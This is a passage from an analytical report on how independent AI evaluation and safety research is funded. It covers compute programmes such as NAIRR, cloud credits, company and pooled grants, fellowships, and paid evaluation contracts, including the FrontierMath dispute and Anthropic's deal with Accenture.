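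Congress may establish NAIRR in law. In June 2026, the House science committee approved a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, by 29 votes to none, according to House Science Committee Republicans. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) notes a new section that would allow NAIRR to accept donations from companies, which the sponsors present as a way to avoid "a massive new federal expenditure". If the bill passes in that form, NAIRR could remain a public source of computing that depends heavily on industry.

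#### How much companies contribute

Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported at the launch that companies and federal agencies planned to contribute similar amounts to the pilot, in the tens of millions of dollars each. The best later figure is a project count in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), which gave 266 projects with agency support and 172 with industry support as of 31 March 2025. Industry therefore accounted for about 39% of the total, although some projects used several resources and may appear in both counts. Its share of the computing could be quite different, since the largest awards came through companies and the Department of Energy.

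Companies also decide what they donate and sometimes what it can be used for. NSF lists $24 million of computing on Nvidia's DGX Cloud, $20 million in Microsoft Azure credits, and enough AWS credits for at least 20 projects. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in model access for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change, which would not help someone who wanted to test Claude for dangerous abilities.

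Companies on the list do not always have resources available. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) listed AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud as "on pause" in September 2025. They were still on pause in January 2026, when *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed IBM, Microsoft Azure and Voltage Park as the active cloud providers.

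#### How a lab applies

Dahan and colleagues give "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of the work NAIRR supports. A lab writes a proposal of less than three pages, and at least two reviewers assess it. A committee then matches successful proposals to resources. Awards take up to three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Recipients have 12 months to use the resources and must make their research openly available.

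For a smaller trial, a lab can request a start-up award of up to three months on a single resource and get a decision within two weeks. A Cornell University team used one for KnotGym, a simulated environment in which models must tie, untie and rearrange ropes. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that AI did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex.

Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists startups and small businesses as eligible, but only if they have federal grants. An evaluation startup funded only by contracts from developers would not qualify.

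Representatives of every resource provider sit on the matching committee, so a company could learn before the work begins that a lab plans to test its models. To protect sensitive plans, applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the companies, but they give up access to the companies' hardware and models.

### How far an award goes

When a lab rents GPUs and runs an open-weight model itself, the cost depends on hours rather than tokens.

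Hugging Face estimated in 2026 that the 1,800 GPU hours needed for one run of MLE-bench, the set of 75 machine-learning competitions described earlier, would cost $2,700, or $1.50 an hour. At that price, $5,000 buys about 3,300 hours, not quite enough for two runs. The 1,800 hours cover only the GPUs on which the agents train their competition entries. The lab must also run the open-weight model that controls the agents.

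Suppose that model needs eight faster GPUs, at an assumed $4 an hour each. Each competition lasts 24 hours. If the lab runs all 75 at once, the bill for the day is:

**75 × 24 × $1.50 + 8 × 24 × $4 = $2,700 + $768 = $3,468**

A $5,000 award would cover one run, with about $1,500 left over. Three runs, to check that the results are stable, would cost $10,404, slightly more than the University of Washington's maximum award. Stanford's top award would pay for 28 runs.

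This estimate assumes that the lab can rent 83 GPUs at the same time, but cloud providers often set a much lower limit for new accounts. If only ten competitions could run at once, the evaluation would take eight days. The competition GPUs would still cost $2,700, but the eight faster ones would run for all eight days and cost $6,144. The same evaluation would then cost $8,844, well beyond a $5,000 award.

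Many useful studies need far less. Adan and colleagues report that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end GPUs to study how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. Even at $10 an hour, that would cost $200, so a PhD student's credits from Google would more than cover it.

### What the credits exclude

Cloud credits do not pay salaries, and they are a poor way to pay human experts. The standard terms for AWS credits exclude Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, unless Amazon makes an exception. They also exclude consulting, training, higher levels of technical support and sales taxes. A lab needs cash for all of these, which is one reason some companies give credits and cash together.

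AWS credits also do not normally cover purchases from AWS Marketplace, where other companies sell software. Whether the credits pay for another developer's model on Amazon's platform may therefore depend on how Amazon bills for it. Google and Microsoft credits can also have limits, so a lab that wants to compare models from several developers should check that its credits cover each model before it designs the evaluation.

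AWS credits also do not cover the upfront fees for reserved machines, which cost less in exchange for a long-term commitment. A lab on credits therefore pays the higher on-demand price or accepts the interruptions of spot instances, and its award runs down faster than a regular customer's budget would for the same work.

### Expiry and the cost of moving

Unused AWS credits expire. Amazon charges the customer for anything the credits do not cover, and a new account needs a valid credit card. A lab that leaves a machine running after its credits run out therefore gets a bill. It must also keep paying for storage unless it moves or deletes the transcripts of its agents' work, and deleting them would make its findings harder for others to check.

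Expiring credits are a particular problem for benchmarks, which are most useful when a lab can run them on each new model. IrokoBench, a test of models in 17 African languages, had five short-term sources of support, including Oracle cloud credits and OpenAI API credits. AfroBench, which covers 64 languages, used credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI, and has a smaller version that others can run more cheaply. Adan and colleagues studied five projects that benchmarked models' capabilities, including these two, and found that none documented access to computing power beyond the current project.

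A lab whose credits run out can apply to a different provider, but moving takes time and money. Cloud providers often charge for data that leaves their systems. At an assumed 9 cents a gigabyte, moving five terabytes of transcripts would cost $450. Staff time is likely to cost more. If an engineer at $100 an hour needs two 40-hour weeks to rebuild the evaluation on another platform, the lab spends $8,000 in cash to use credits that may be worth $5,000.

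The difficulty of switching clouds depends on how the lab built its software. Programs packaged with everything they need, using standard tools, will run on most clouds, but code that relies on one provider's own databases or automated services may need rewriting. Stanford prefers projects that use particular Google services, so its winners are more likely to find it expensive to leave Google.

Moving to different hardware can also affect the results. On MLE-bench, agents have a 24-hour limit, so a faster GPU lets them train larger models or try more ideas. A lab that changed hardware between two evaluations would have to rerun some of the older models on the new machines. Otherwise, it could credit an agent for a higher score that came from the faster GPU.

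### Providers with a stake in the models

The largest cloud providers are also involved in developing frontier models. Google trains Gemini, Amazon trains Nova, and both have invested in Anthropic. Microsoft has its own models and a large stake in OpenAI. Nvidia, the largest donor to NAIRR by stated value, releases open-weight models and has invested in several developers. Voltage Park makes its money from renting out GPUs and does not train frontier models.

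These ties mean that a lab can avoid support from a developer and still take it from an investor in that developer. If it uses Google credits to test Claude, it receives nothing from Anthropic, but Google would benefit if Claude did well. If it uses the same credits to test an OpenAI model, its supporter is a competitor of OpenAI. Readers could reasonably worry about either tie, so a lab should disclose who supplied its computing as well as its money.

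A lab may not have full control over whether it discloses its cloud credits. Google asks recipients to acknowledge its research credits and supplies a sentence they can use. AWS forbids any public disclosure about promotional credits without its written consent, but reserves the right to name recipients of its research credits. AWS may well consent to an ordinary acknowledgement in a paper, but a lab should get that consent before accepting the credits, since it may later need to declare them as a conflict of interest.

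The AWS terms also require recipients to keep confidential anything they learn about Amazon's services by using them, including information about security. Read literally, this could cover flaws that a lab finds in a model Amazon provides. Google has asked for secrecy more narrowly, from researchers who join its Research Innovators programme. They can get extra credits and publicity, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement and a marketing release.

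Amazon can cancel credits at any time. Adan and colleagues treat this power as a limit on independence, even if a provider never uses it. They rated independence as high in only two of the 12 African projects. One was Sunbird's, which had a foundation grant. In the other, South African universities used their own computers and paid for extra cloud time, some of it from Amazon. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly built into their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests, and that 12 projects are too few for a statistical finding.

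A cloud provider without its own frontier models has less to gain from a good result for any one model, but it is not fully neutral, because model developers may be among its best customers. For a lab that can choose, the safest credits come from a provider with no stake in the model under test or its main competitors. This excludes many of the companies that give the most computing.

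## Research grants from AI companies

Unlike credits, a cash grant can pay salaries. An award of $500,000 might support two or three researchers for a year, along with some of the experts and computing they need.

A grant programme needs someone to choose the topics, review the proposals, and decide who owns the work and who can read drafts. A developer that runs its own programme can make all these decisions itself. When several companies pay into a shared fund, they can leave some of the decisions to an outside body.

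### A grant from one company

Thinking Machines Lab, a developer that releases open-weight models, set up a safety research programme in 2026. The programme offers in-kind support of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models, which means training them further on selected examples.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists topics the company suggests, including testing whether a model's safeguards survive further training and estimating the most harm someone could do with a model after its release. Applicants can also propose their own topics.

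Thinking Machines Lab also chooses who receives its grants. Applicants had until 25 September to send a one-page summary and their CVs, which the company promised in *Safety Research Grants* to review within a week. The criteria for evaluations include whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Successful applicants get up to six months of support, with scheduled check-ins.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) lets researchers keep ownership of their papers and datasets but gives the company a permanent licence to use them for any legal purpose, including training its own models. This is awkward for a lab that builds a benchmark, because a model that has trained on the questions may score well from memory. The researchers must also put an open licence on anything they publish or disclose to third parties, so they would struggle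 to share secret test questions with a government or another developer.

The most restrictive condition is that researchers need the company's written approval before they publish work that mentions the company or uses its materials, which include its services. The grant consists of credits for one of those services, so this condition probably covers most funded projects. The terms set no deadline for a decision and do not limit the reasons for refusal. A lab that used the credits to find a serious flaw in Inkling, the company's own open-weight model, would need the company's permission to publish the finding.

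Thinking Machines Lab's *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) has the same wording for a different programme, which suggests that this is a standard clause to protect the company's name and technology. The company may not have written it with safety findings in mind. An organisation can also negotiate a separate agreement that overrides the terms. But the clause could protect the company's secrets just as well, without giving it a veto, by setting a fixed period in which the company can ask for confidential details to be removed.

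A lab could avoid the restriction by downloading Inkling and testing it on its own machines, if it can pay for them.

Researchers also need written approval to acknowledge the grant and must use wording the company has approved, but the company can publicise their names without asking. As with Amazon's cloud credits, a lab should get permission to disclose the support before accepting it. It should also check its insurance, because the terms cap the company's liability at $100 but make the researchers responsible for legal claims against the company that arise from their work.

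The interactivity programme pays $100,000 in cash. An institution can use at most 10% of that for overhead, the charge that universities add for buildings and administration. Suppose a university normally charges 50% on top of direct research costs. The grant could pay for $90,000 of research and $10,000 of overhead, but the university would usually charge $45,000. The researcher would have to find the other $35,000, persuade the university to waive it, or decline the grant. The safety programme pays no overhead.

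### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. In October 2023, the forum announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from those four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives one total for all eight contributors and does not state the companies' share.

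The fund's main purpose was to support new evaluations and red-teaming methods, particularly for dangerous capabilities. The companies had promised the White House they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their models, and the Forum presented the fund as part of keeping that promise.

The companies initially had an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, administer the fund, with advice from a committee of independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies. Meridian said in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies, so the funders still had input.

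#### Two rounds of grants

The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants, in April 2024, was by invitation. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says the money went to researchers working on evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks. The fund would support only research on deployed models. Even if a developer gave it access, a lab could not use a grant to test a model before release, when the findings might still delay or change the launch.

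The second round was open to academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission. It began in November 2024 with two requests for proposals (RFPs). The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity each offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for up to a year. A third *RFP* (2024), on AI agents and synthetic media, followed in December with a limit of $500,000.

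In each call, the fund listed research it wanted but also welcomed other ideas within the subject. In the cybersecurity call, for example, it asked for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Recruiting enough people for a reliable comparison is expensive, which helps explain why the awards were so much larger than a typical grant of credits.

The calls required applicants to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign the fund's standard grant agreement, and linked to a template of the agreement. Reviewers favoured open publication but accepted limits where it could cause harm, which matters for a biosecurity test whose questions might themselves be dangerous. All three calls said that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal.

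On 11 December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 recipients of AI Safety Fund grants, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They included evaluation labs such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, as well as universities and companies, and their subjects ranged from biological threats to the oversight of AI agents. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives a total of more than $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each, but does not list the individual amounts.

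The announcement came almost 11 months after the first deadline. Some recipients may have started work earlier, but if a lab designed its proposal around the best models of January 2025, those models could have been out of date by the time it published.

#### The change of administrator

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund directly. The fund's manager now belongs to the industry that the recipients evaluate, which weakens the case for calling the fund pooled funding.

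The change came between the second round's deadlines and the announcement of its winners. The announcement describes a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or indicate whether they finished before Meridian left. The Frontier Model Forum's current page on the programme, *AI Safety Fund*, does not repeat the assurance about critics. Nothing suggests that the Forum has turned away a critical proposal, but it could easily reassure applicants by naming the people who make the decisions and publishing each award.

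The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to AI safety and security research, but it has not said how much is left. The second round used about half of the original sum, and the first round and administration must have used some of the rest. Without new contributions, the fund probably could not afford another round of the same size.

### The Alignment Project

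The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Governments, companies, foundations and investors support it. The project funds research on keeping AI systems under control and making them behave as people intend, so an evaluation lab is a good fit only if its tests help develop or check ways of doing this.

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the initial fund was more than £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits. In February 2026, new backers including OpenAI and Microsoft helped add £12 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the new total as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution is about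 21% of the total and nearly half of the new money.

The companies' full share is harder to work out. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project, lists the AWS credits as an addition to the £15 million. If that is right, OpenAI and AWS account for up to £10.6 million of £32 million, or about a third. If the credits are instead part of the £27 million, the two companies' share could be as high as 39%. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Anthropic is also providing computing, but the institute's announcement gives no separate figure for Anthropic or Microsoft.

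#### Who chose the projects

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of the total. Each shortlisted team worked with a research sponsor for four weeks to improve its proposal. The institute gave the final assessment to a separate panel so that sponsors would not judge proposals they had helped write.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its $7.5 million grant did not influence the selection process and only let the project fund more proposals that had already passed review. The dates support this, since applications had closed in September 2025 and OpenAI joined too late to shape the call. A developer that pays after experts have ranked the proposals has little opportunity to steer the research, and other funds could copy the arrangement.

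The same argument does not apply to Anthropic and AWS, which supported the project from the start. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore favour particular projects without breaking the rules, although the guidance does not show that any did.

Two of the project's seven advisers also have ties to developers. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works with Google DeepMind. The other five have no such position listed. The advisers bring useful knowledge, but because they guide the project's research focus, the project should say whether they withdraw from decisions that affect their companies.

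#### What recipients sign

The terms can differ between recipients because each funder may use its own agreement. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has a standard agreement, but it applies only to projects the department funds, so researchers funded by a company in the coalition may have to accept different conditions.

Under the department's agreement, researchers own their results and give the government a broad licence to use, publish and sell them. Researchers must acknowledge the department's support and get its consent before disclosing its confidential information. The clauses on ownership, confidentiality and publicity do not require them to get approval for their papers. These terms are much better for an evaluation lab than the Thinking Machines terms.

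The payment schedule is less convenient because the department normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has paid for the work. A small lab that spends £30,000 a month would claim its January costs in mid-February, and even if the department approved the claim immediately, the money might not arrive until mid-March. By then, the lab would have spent £75,000 of its own money. The project can make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

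Either side can also end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. The department can suspend or reclaim the grant if a lab accepts money from another funder whose activities are likely to damage the department's reputation. This clause is especially relevant to labs with several funders.

| | Thinking Machines safety grants | AI Safety Fund, second round | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
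| Who pays | One developer | Four developers and four philanthropic funders | Governments, companies, foundations and investors |
| Who runs it | The developer | Meridian, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AI Security Institute |
| Usual maximum | $50,000 in credits | $600,000, or $500,000 for agents and synthetic media | £1 million, with credits available |
| From deadline to result | One week promised | Almost 11 months to the public announcement | About five months to the public announcement |
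| Conditions on results | Company approval for work that uses its materials or names it | Open licence preferred, with exceptions for safety | Under the department's agreement, researchers own results and license them to the government |

A single company can move faster than a group of funders, but when several developers share the cost of a grant, one that dislikes a lab's finding cannot cut off all the money. This protection is weaker if all the funders dislike the same finding, such as evidence that the industry's safeguards do not work.

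Shared funds are not necessarily more permanent either. The UK AI Security Institute said in February 2026 that a second round would open in the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Two earlier programmes

In December 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt to support research on keeping AI systems safe once they surpass human abilities. The programme offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for $150,000 fellowships, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

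OpenAI wanted its Superalignment Fast Grants to attract newcomers. It told applicants that they needed no experience in alignment and would hear back within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline, according to *Super alignment Fast Grants*, the University of Nairobi's copy of the call. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's organisation, Schmidt Futures. If so, OpenAI's own share was at most $5 million, less than it later gave to the Alignment Project.

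OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, but the grants still reached researchers. An Oxford team led by Philip Torr and Ani Calinescu announced an award that November. *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, put the acceptance rate below 2%, far lower than for either of the shared funds. At those odds, even a simple application is a poor use of a small lab's time unless the lab can reuse the proposal elsewhere.

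Anthropic's 2024 call was more directly useful to evaluation labs because it asked for the evaluations themselves. The company wanted tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as well as measures of other advanced capabilities and better tools for building evaluations. It also hoped to run regular trials with thousands of participants to measure how much models help people.

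The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* reports that successful applicants for Anthropic's funding would spend a few weeks on a pilot. If it went well, Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Developers could distribute or sell their evaluations to others, including governments and competing labs.

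Anthropic's funding was part grant and part contract. Anthropic chose the subjects because it needed the tests for its own models, and a lab could not count on the full sum until it had finished the pilot. The right to sell the tests to others gave the lab some independence, since it could recover its costs even if Anthropic lost interest. The Stack could not establish how Anthropic would share the best evaluations with the rest of the industry, and had asked the company to explain.

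### Fellowships

Fellowships support individuals for a fixed period rather than an organisation's project. Anthropic's fellowship provides researchers with pay, computing resources and mentors from the company. OpenAI's similar programme runs from September 2026 to February 2027. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) reports that participants get a stipend, access to OpenAI's models and technical support for work on topics such as robustness and privacy.

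For a fellow new to the field, a mentor may be more valuable than the money. An experienced researcher can help the fellow choose a manageable question and spot mistakes early, and may know things about the models that outsiders do not. A small lab could benefit later if it hires the fellow.

The same closeness makes a fellowship a poor basis for an independent evaluation of the host company. An ordinary grant funder might see a draft at the end, if at all, but a mentor is likely to discuss the research from the beginning, including which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. A fellow who hopes for a job at the company also has a reason to avoid annoying it. Readers should treat a fellow's paper about the host's models as work done with the company, even if the fellow is not an employee.

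## Paid contracts for benchmarks and evaluations

A developer can pay a lab to build a particular benchmark or test one of its models. The lab can spend the money on salaries, but it may have to criticise its client's product. Much depends on the terms the two sides agree before testing begins.

### What a contract settles

The price can be a fixed sum or a rate for the time worked. For example, a lab might agree to test a model for a fixed $150,000, expecting four people to spend six weeks on it at $5,000 a week each. That would cost $120,000 and leave $30,000 for overheads. If the developer supplies a faulty version of the model and the lab loses two weeks, staff would cost another $40,000, bringing the total to $10,000 more than the fee. At a weekly rate, the developer would pay for the delay. In either case, payment should be due when the lab delivers its report, whatever the results,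 because a client that can reject a report as unsatisfactory can also withhold the money over a bad score.

The scope covers which model the lab will test, what it will test for, and with what tools. Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so a careful lab insists on naming the exact version it tested. Otherwise the developer could apply the lab's findings to a version the lab did not test.

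Who owns a benchmark's questions affects the lab's later income as well as its independence. If the lab keeps ownership, it can recover the cost of a $300,000 benchmark by selling licences to three developers for $100,000 each. If the first client owns the benchmark, that client has to cover the whole cost, and the lab may need its permission to show the questions to anyone else.

A client can also see the questions and answers without owning them. A developer could then train a model on them, though if it had only the questions, it would first have to work out the answers. Even a lab that doesn't give the developer a copy usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a model, so it needs the developer to promise not to keep or study them.

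Confidentiality clauses protect technical secrets, but they can also hide a contract's existence. Evaluators may have good reasons to conceal a lot. METR (2026), for example, sorts information, including its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A lab can accept such secrecy without harming its readers if the contract sets an end date, such as the day the model or benchmark becomes public.

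The right to publish can be strong or weak, depending on whether the company can comment on a draft, remove confidential details, or stop publication altogether. Until recently, METR accepted that Anthropic could stop publication, even though METR was working for free. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions.

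The lab and the company also need to agree on what happens if the company pulls out. METR acknowledged in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the four participating companies could have left the process silently at any time. A paid contract could let the lab publish what it had found by then, or at least announce that the work had stopped.

### FrontierMath

Several of these terms caused trouble for Epoch AI, the nonprofit that created the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. In return, OpenAI owns the 300 advanced problems it commissioned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

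More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the benchmark, which Epoch launched in November 2024. The contract barred Epoch from publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the launch, but OpenAI did not agree until later, in time for an announcement of its own.

OpenAI announced its new model o3 on 20 December 2024, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. Earlier models had solved no more than 2% of the problems. On the same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

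Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the LessWrong post by an Epoch contractor that started the public dispute in January 2025.

Epoch was partly responsible for some contributors not knowing that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract prevented it from naming OpenAI in public, but Epoch later acknowledged that it could have told every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company. It told only some of them. Knowing this would have been enough for a mathematician who did not want to help an AI developer to decline.

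#### Who held the problems and solutions

OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions for most of the benchmark. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems as a holdout set, which evaluators use to check whether a model does equally well on questions its developer could not prepare for. The protection was incomplete because OpenAI would still receive the problem statements and could in principle have asked its own mathematicians to solve them.

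The holdout set was also not ready when OpenAI announced the score. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote in January 2025 that the set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for o3's result until running its own test. He believed, however, that OpenAI had reported the score accurately.

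A set of 50 problems can reveal only a large discrepancy. If a model's true success rate were 25%, its score on 50 problems would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points:

**√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.061**

The standard error on the other 250 problems would be about 2.7 points. With both standard errors taken into account, the scores would have to differ by about 13 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Chance could therefore explain even a suspicious-looking gap, such as a score of 25% on the problems OpenAI had seen and 15% on the holdout set.

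OpenAI had also agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company kept such a promise. Even without training on the problems, a company that can run the benchmark whenever it likes can test many versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. The score may then overstate how well the model would do on new mathematics.

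#### Epoch's own score for o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch tested it on FrontierMath. The model scored about 10%, well under half the figure from December.

Epoch suggested several reasons for the difference in scores. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or let the model do more computing before it answered. The two tests also used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. OpenAI had said at the time that the high score required a lot of computing, and its results included a lower figure close to the one Epoch later found.

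The gap therefore isn't good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it shows why the most valuable part of Epoch's contract was the right to independently test any company's model on them and publish the results. Epoch was free to report a score lower than its client's headline figure.

#### The apology and what changed

Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. Critics were angrier at OpenAI. In Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus argues that OpenAI staged the presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was. He also calls on the company to reveal its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when the article appeared.

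Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It kept working for OpenAI, which had already commissioned another set of even harder problems.

The new policy addresses the secrecy but not the unequal access. Epoch still needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems and solutions with anyone else. If OpenAI and Google both report FrontierMath scores, OpenAI has had a chance to study most of the test and Google has not. A contract could avoid this by giving the sponsor no more access than its competitors get, although the sponsor might then pay less or lose interest.

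### What Epoch sells now

Epoch AI lists two contracts for OpenAI in 2026, one for an audit of FrontierMath's data and one for software that checks proposed solutions to *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of problems that mathematicians had not solved. Unsolved problems have no answer key to leak, so the second contract avoids one of the main difficulties with the original benchmark.

In the same year, Google DeepMind paid Epoch to test its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath problems that Google's competitor owns. Google DeepMind and xAI paid Epoch for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Epoch also has clients that do not develop frontier models, including the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, the European Union's AI Office and Blitzy, a startup that bought software engineering evaluations.

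Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. For example, if a test costs Epoch $100,000 and a developer pays $60,000, donations cover the other $40,000. If the developer pays $130,000, Epoch puts the $30,000 profit into its public research, as it does with any profit.

A high price can also make a client harder to lose. Epoch's donations give it some protection from this. It lists about $26.7 million in donations and grants for 2026, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October, some of which may be for later years. It names clients but gives no contract amounts, and it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000, so readers can't tell how much it relies on each client. Publishing each client's share of income, even in broad bands, would fix this without revealing individual prices.

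### Companies that sell testing

Startups that sell model evaluations don't have comparable donations to rely on, although many have investors. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used its evaluations. In September 2025, it announced $80 million in funding and said it had millions of dollars in annual revenue. Developers have described some of its results in the documents they publish with new models. This gives the public useful information, but the developers choose what to include.

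Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same prompt. It turns the votes into a public ranking and sells evaluations based on the same kind of feedback. In January 2026, it said this business had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million within four months of launch. Developers can also test unreleased models on the site. Arena earns money from companies that compete in its ranking, but the ranking would be worth much less to those companies if people stopped trusting it.

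Evaluation startups depend on being credible, which gives them a reason to resist pressure from any one client. But there are only a few developers of frontier models, so a startup with four large clients could lose a quarter of its revenue by annoying one of them. Investors' money would help it survive the loss for a while, but investors also expect revenue to grow.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

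The largest publicly announced commitment to paid evaluation is Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm with hundreds of thousands of employees. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic said it would bring in Accenture evaluators, led by Faculty, the firm's specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming, tests of safeguards and alignment assessments among their tasks. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

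As embedded evaluators, Accenture's staff can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to the developer's employees. An outside lab that gets a finished model for two weeks can test what it does, but would struggle to discover that the company had ignored a warning three months earlier. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents.

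The two $1 billion figures are expected investments, not the price of a contract, and Accenture will make one of those investments itself. Building capacity could include recruitment, training, software and computing as well as evaluations. The deal will therefore probably pay for less than $2 billion of testing.

#### A supplier that is also a customer

Accenture already had a large business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, the companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture uses Claude and helps other companies adopt it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

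Accenture has two reasons to avoid a damaging finding. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, and bad news about Claude could make Accenture's consulting services harder to sell. However, Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the 2025 Anthropic deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It could therefore move some clients to a competitor's models if Claude turned out to be unsafe. That makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it might not treat the two developers equally.

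Accenture's size is a good argument in its favour. The firm had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue, and losing the contract would hardly threaten the firm. Losing a $1 million contract would be much more serious for a nonprofit with a $2 million budget. The Accenture staff who run the evaluations may be more worried about losing the contract, because it could account for a large part of their unit's income. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, so shareholders evidently considered the relationship valuable.

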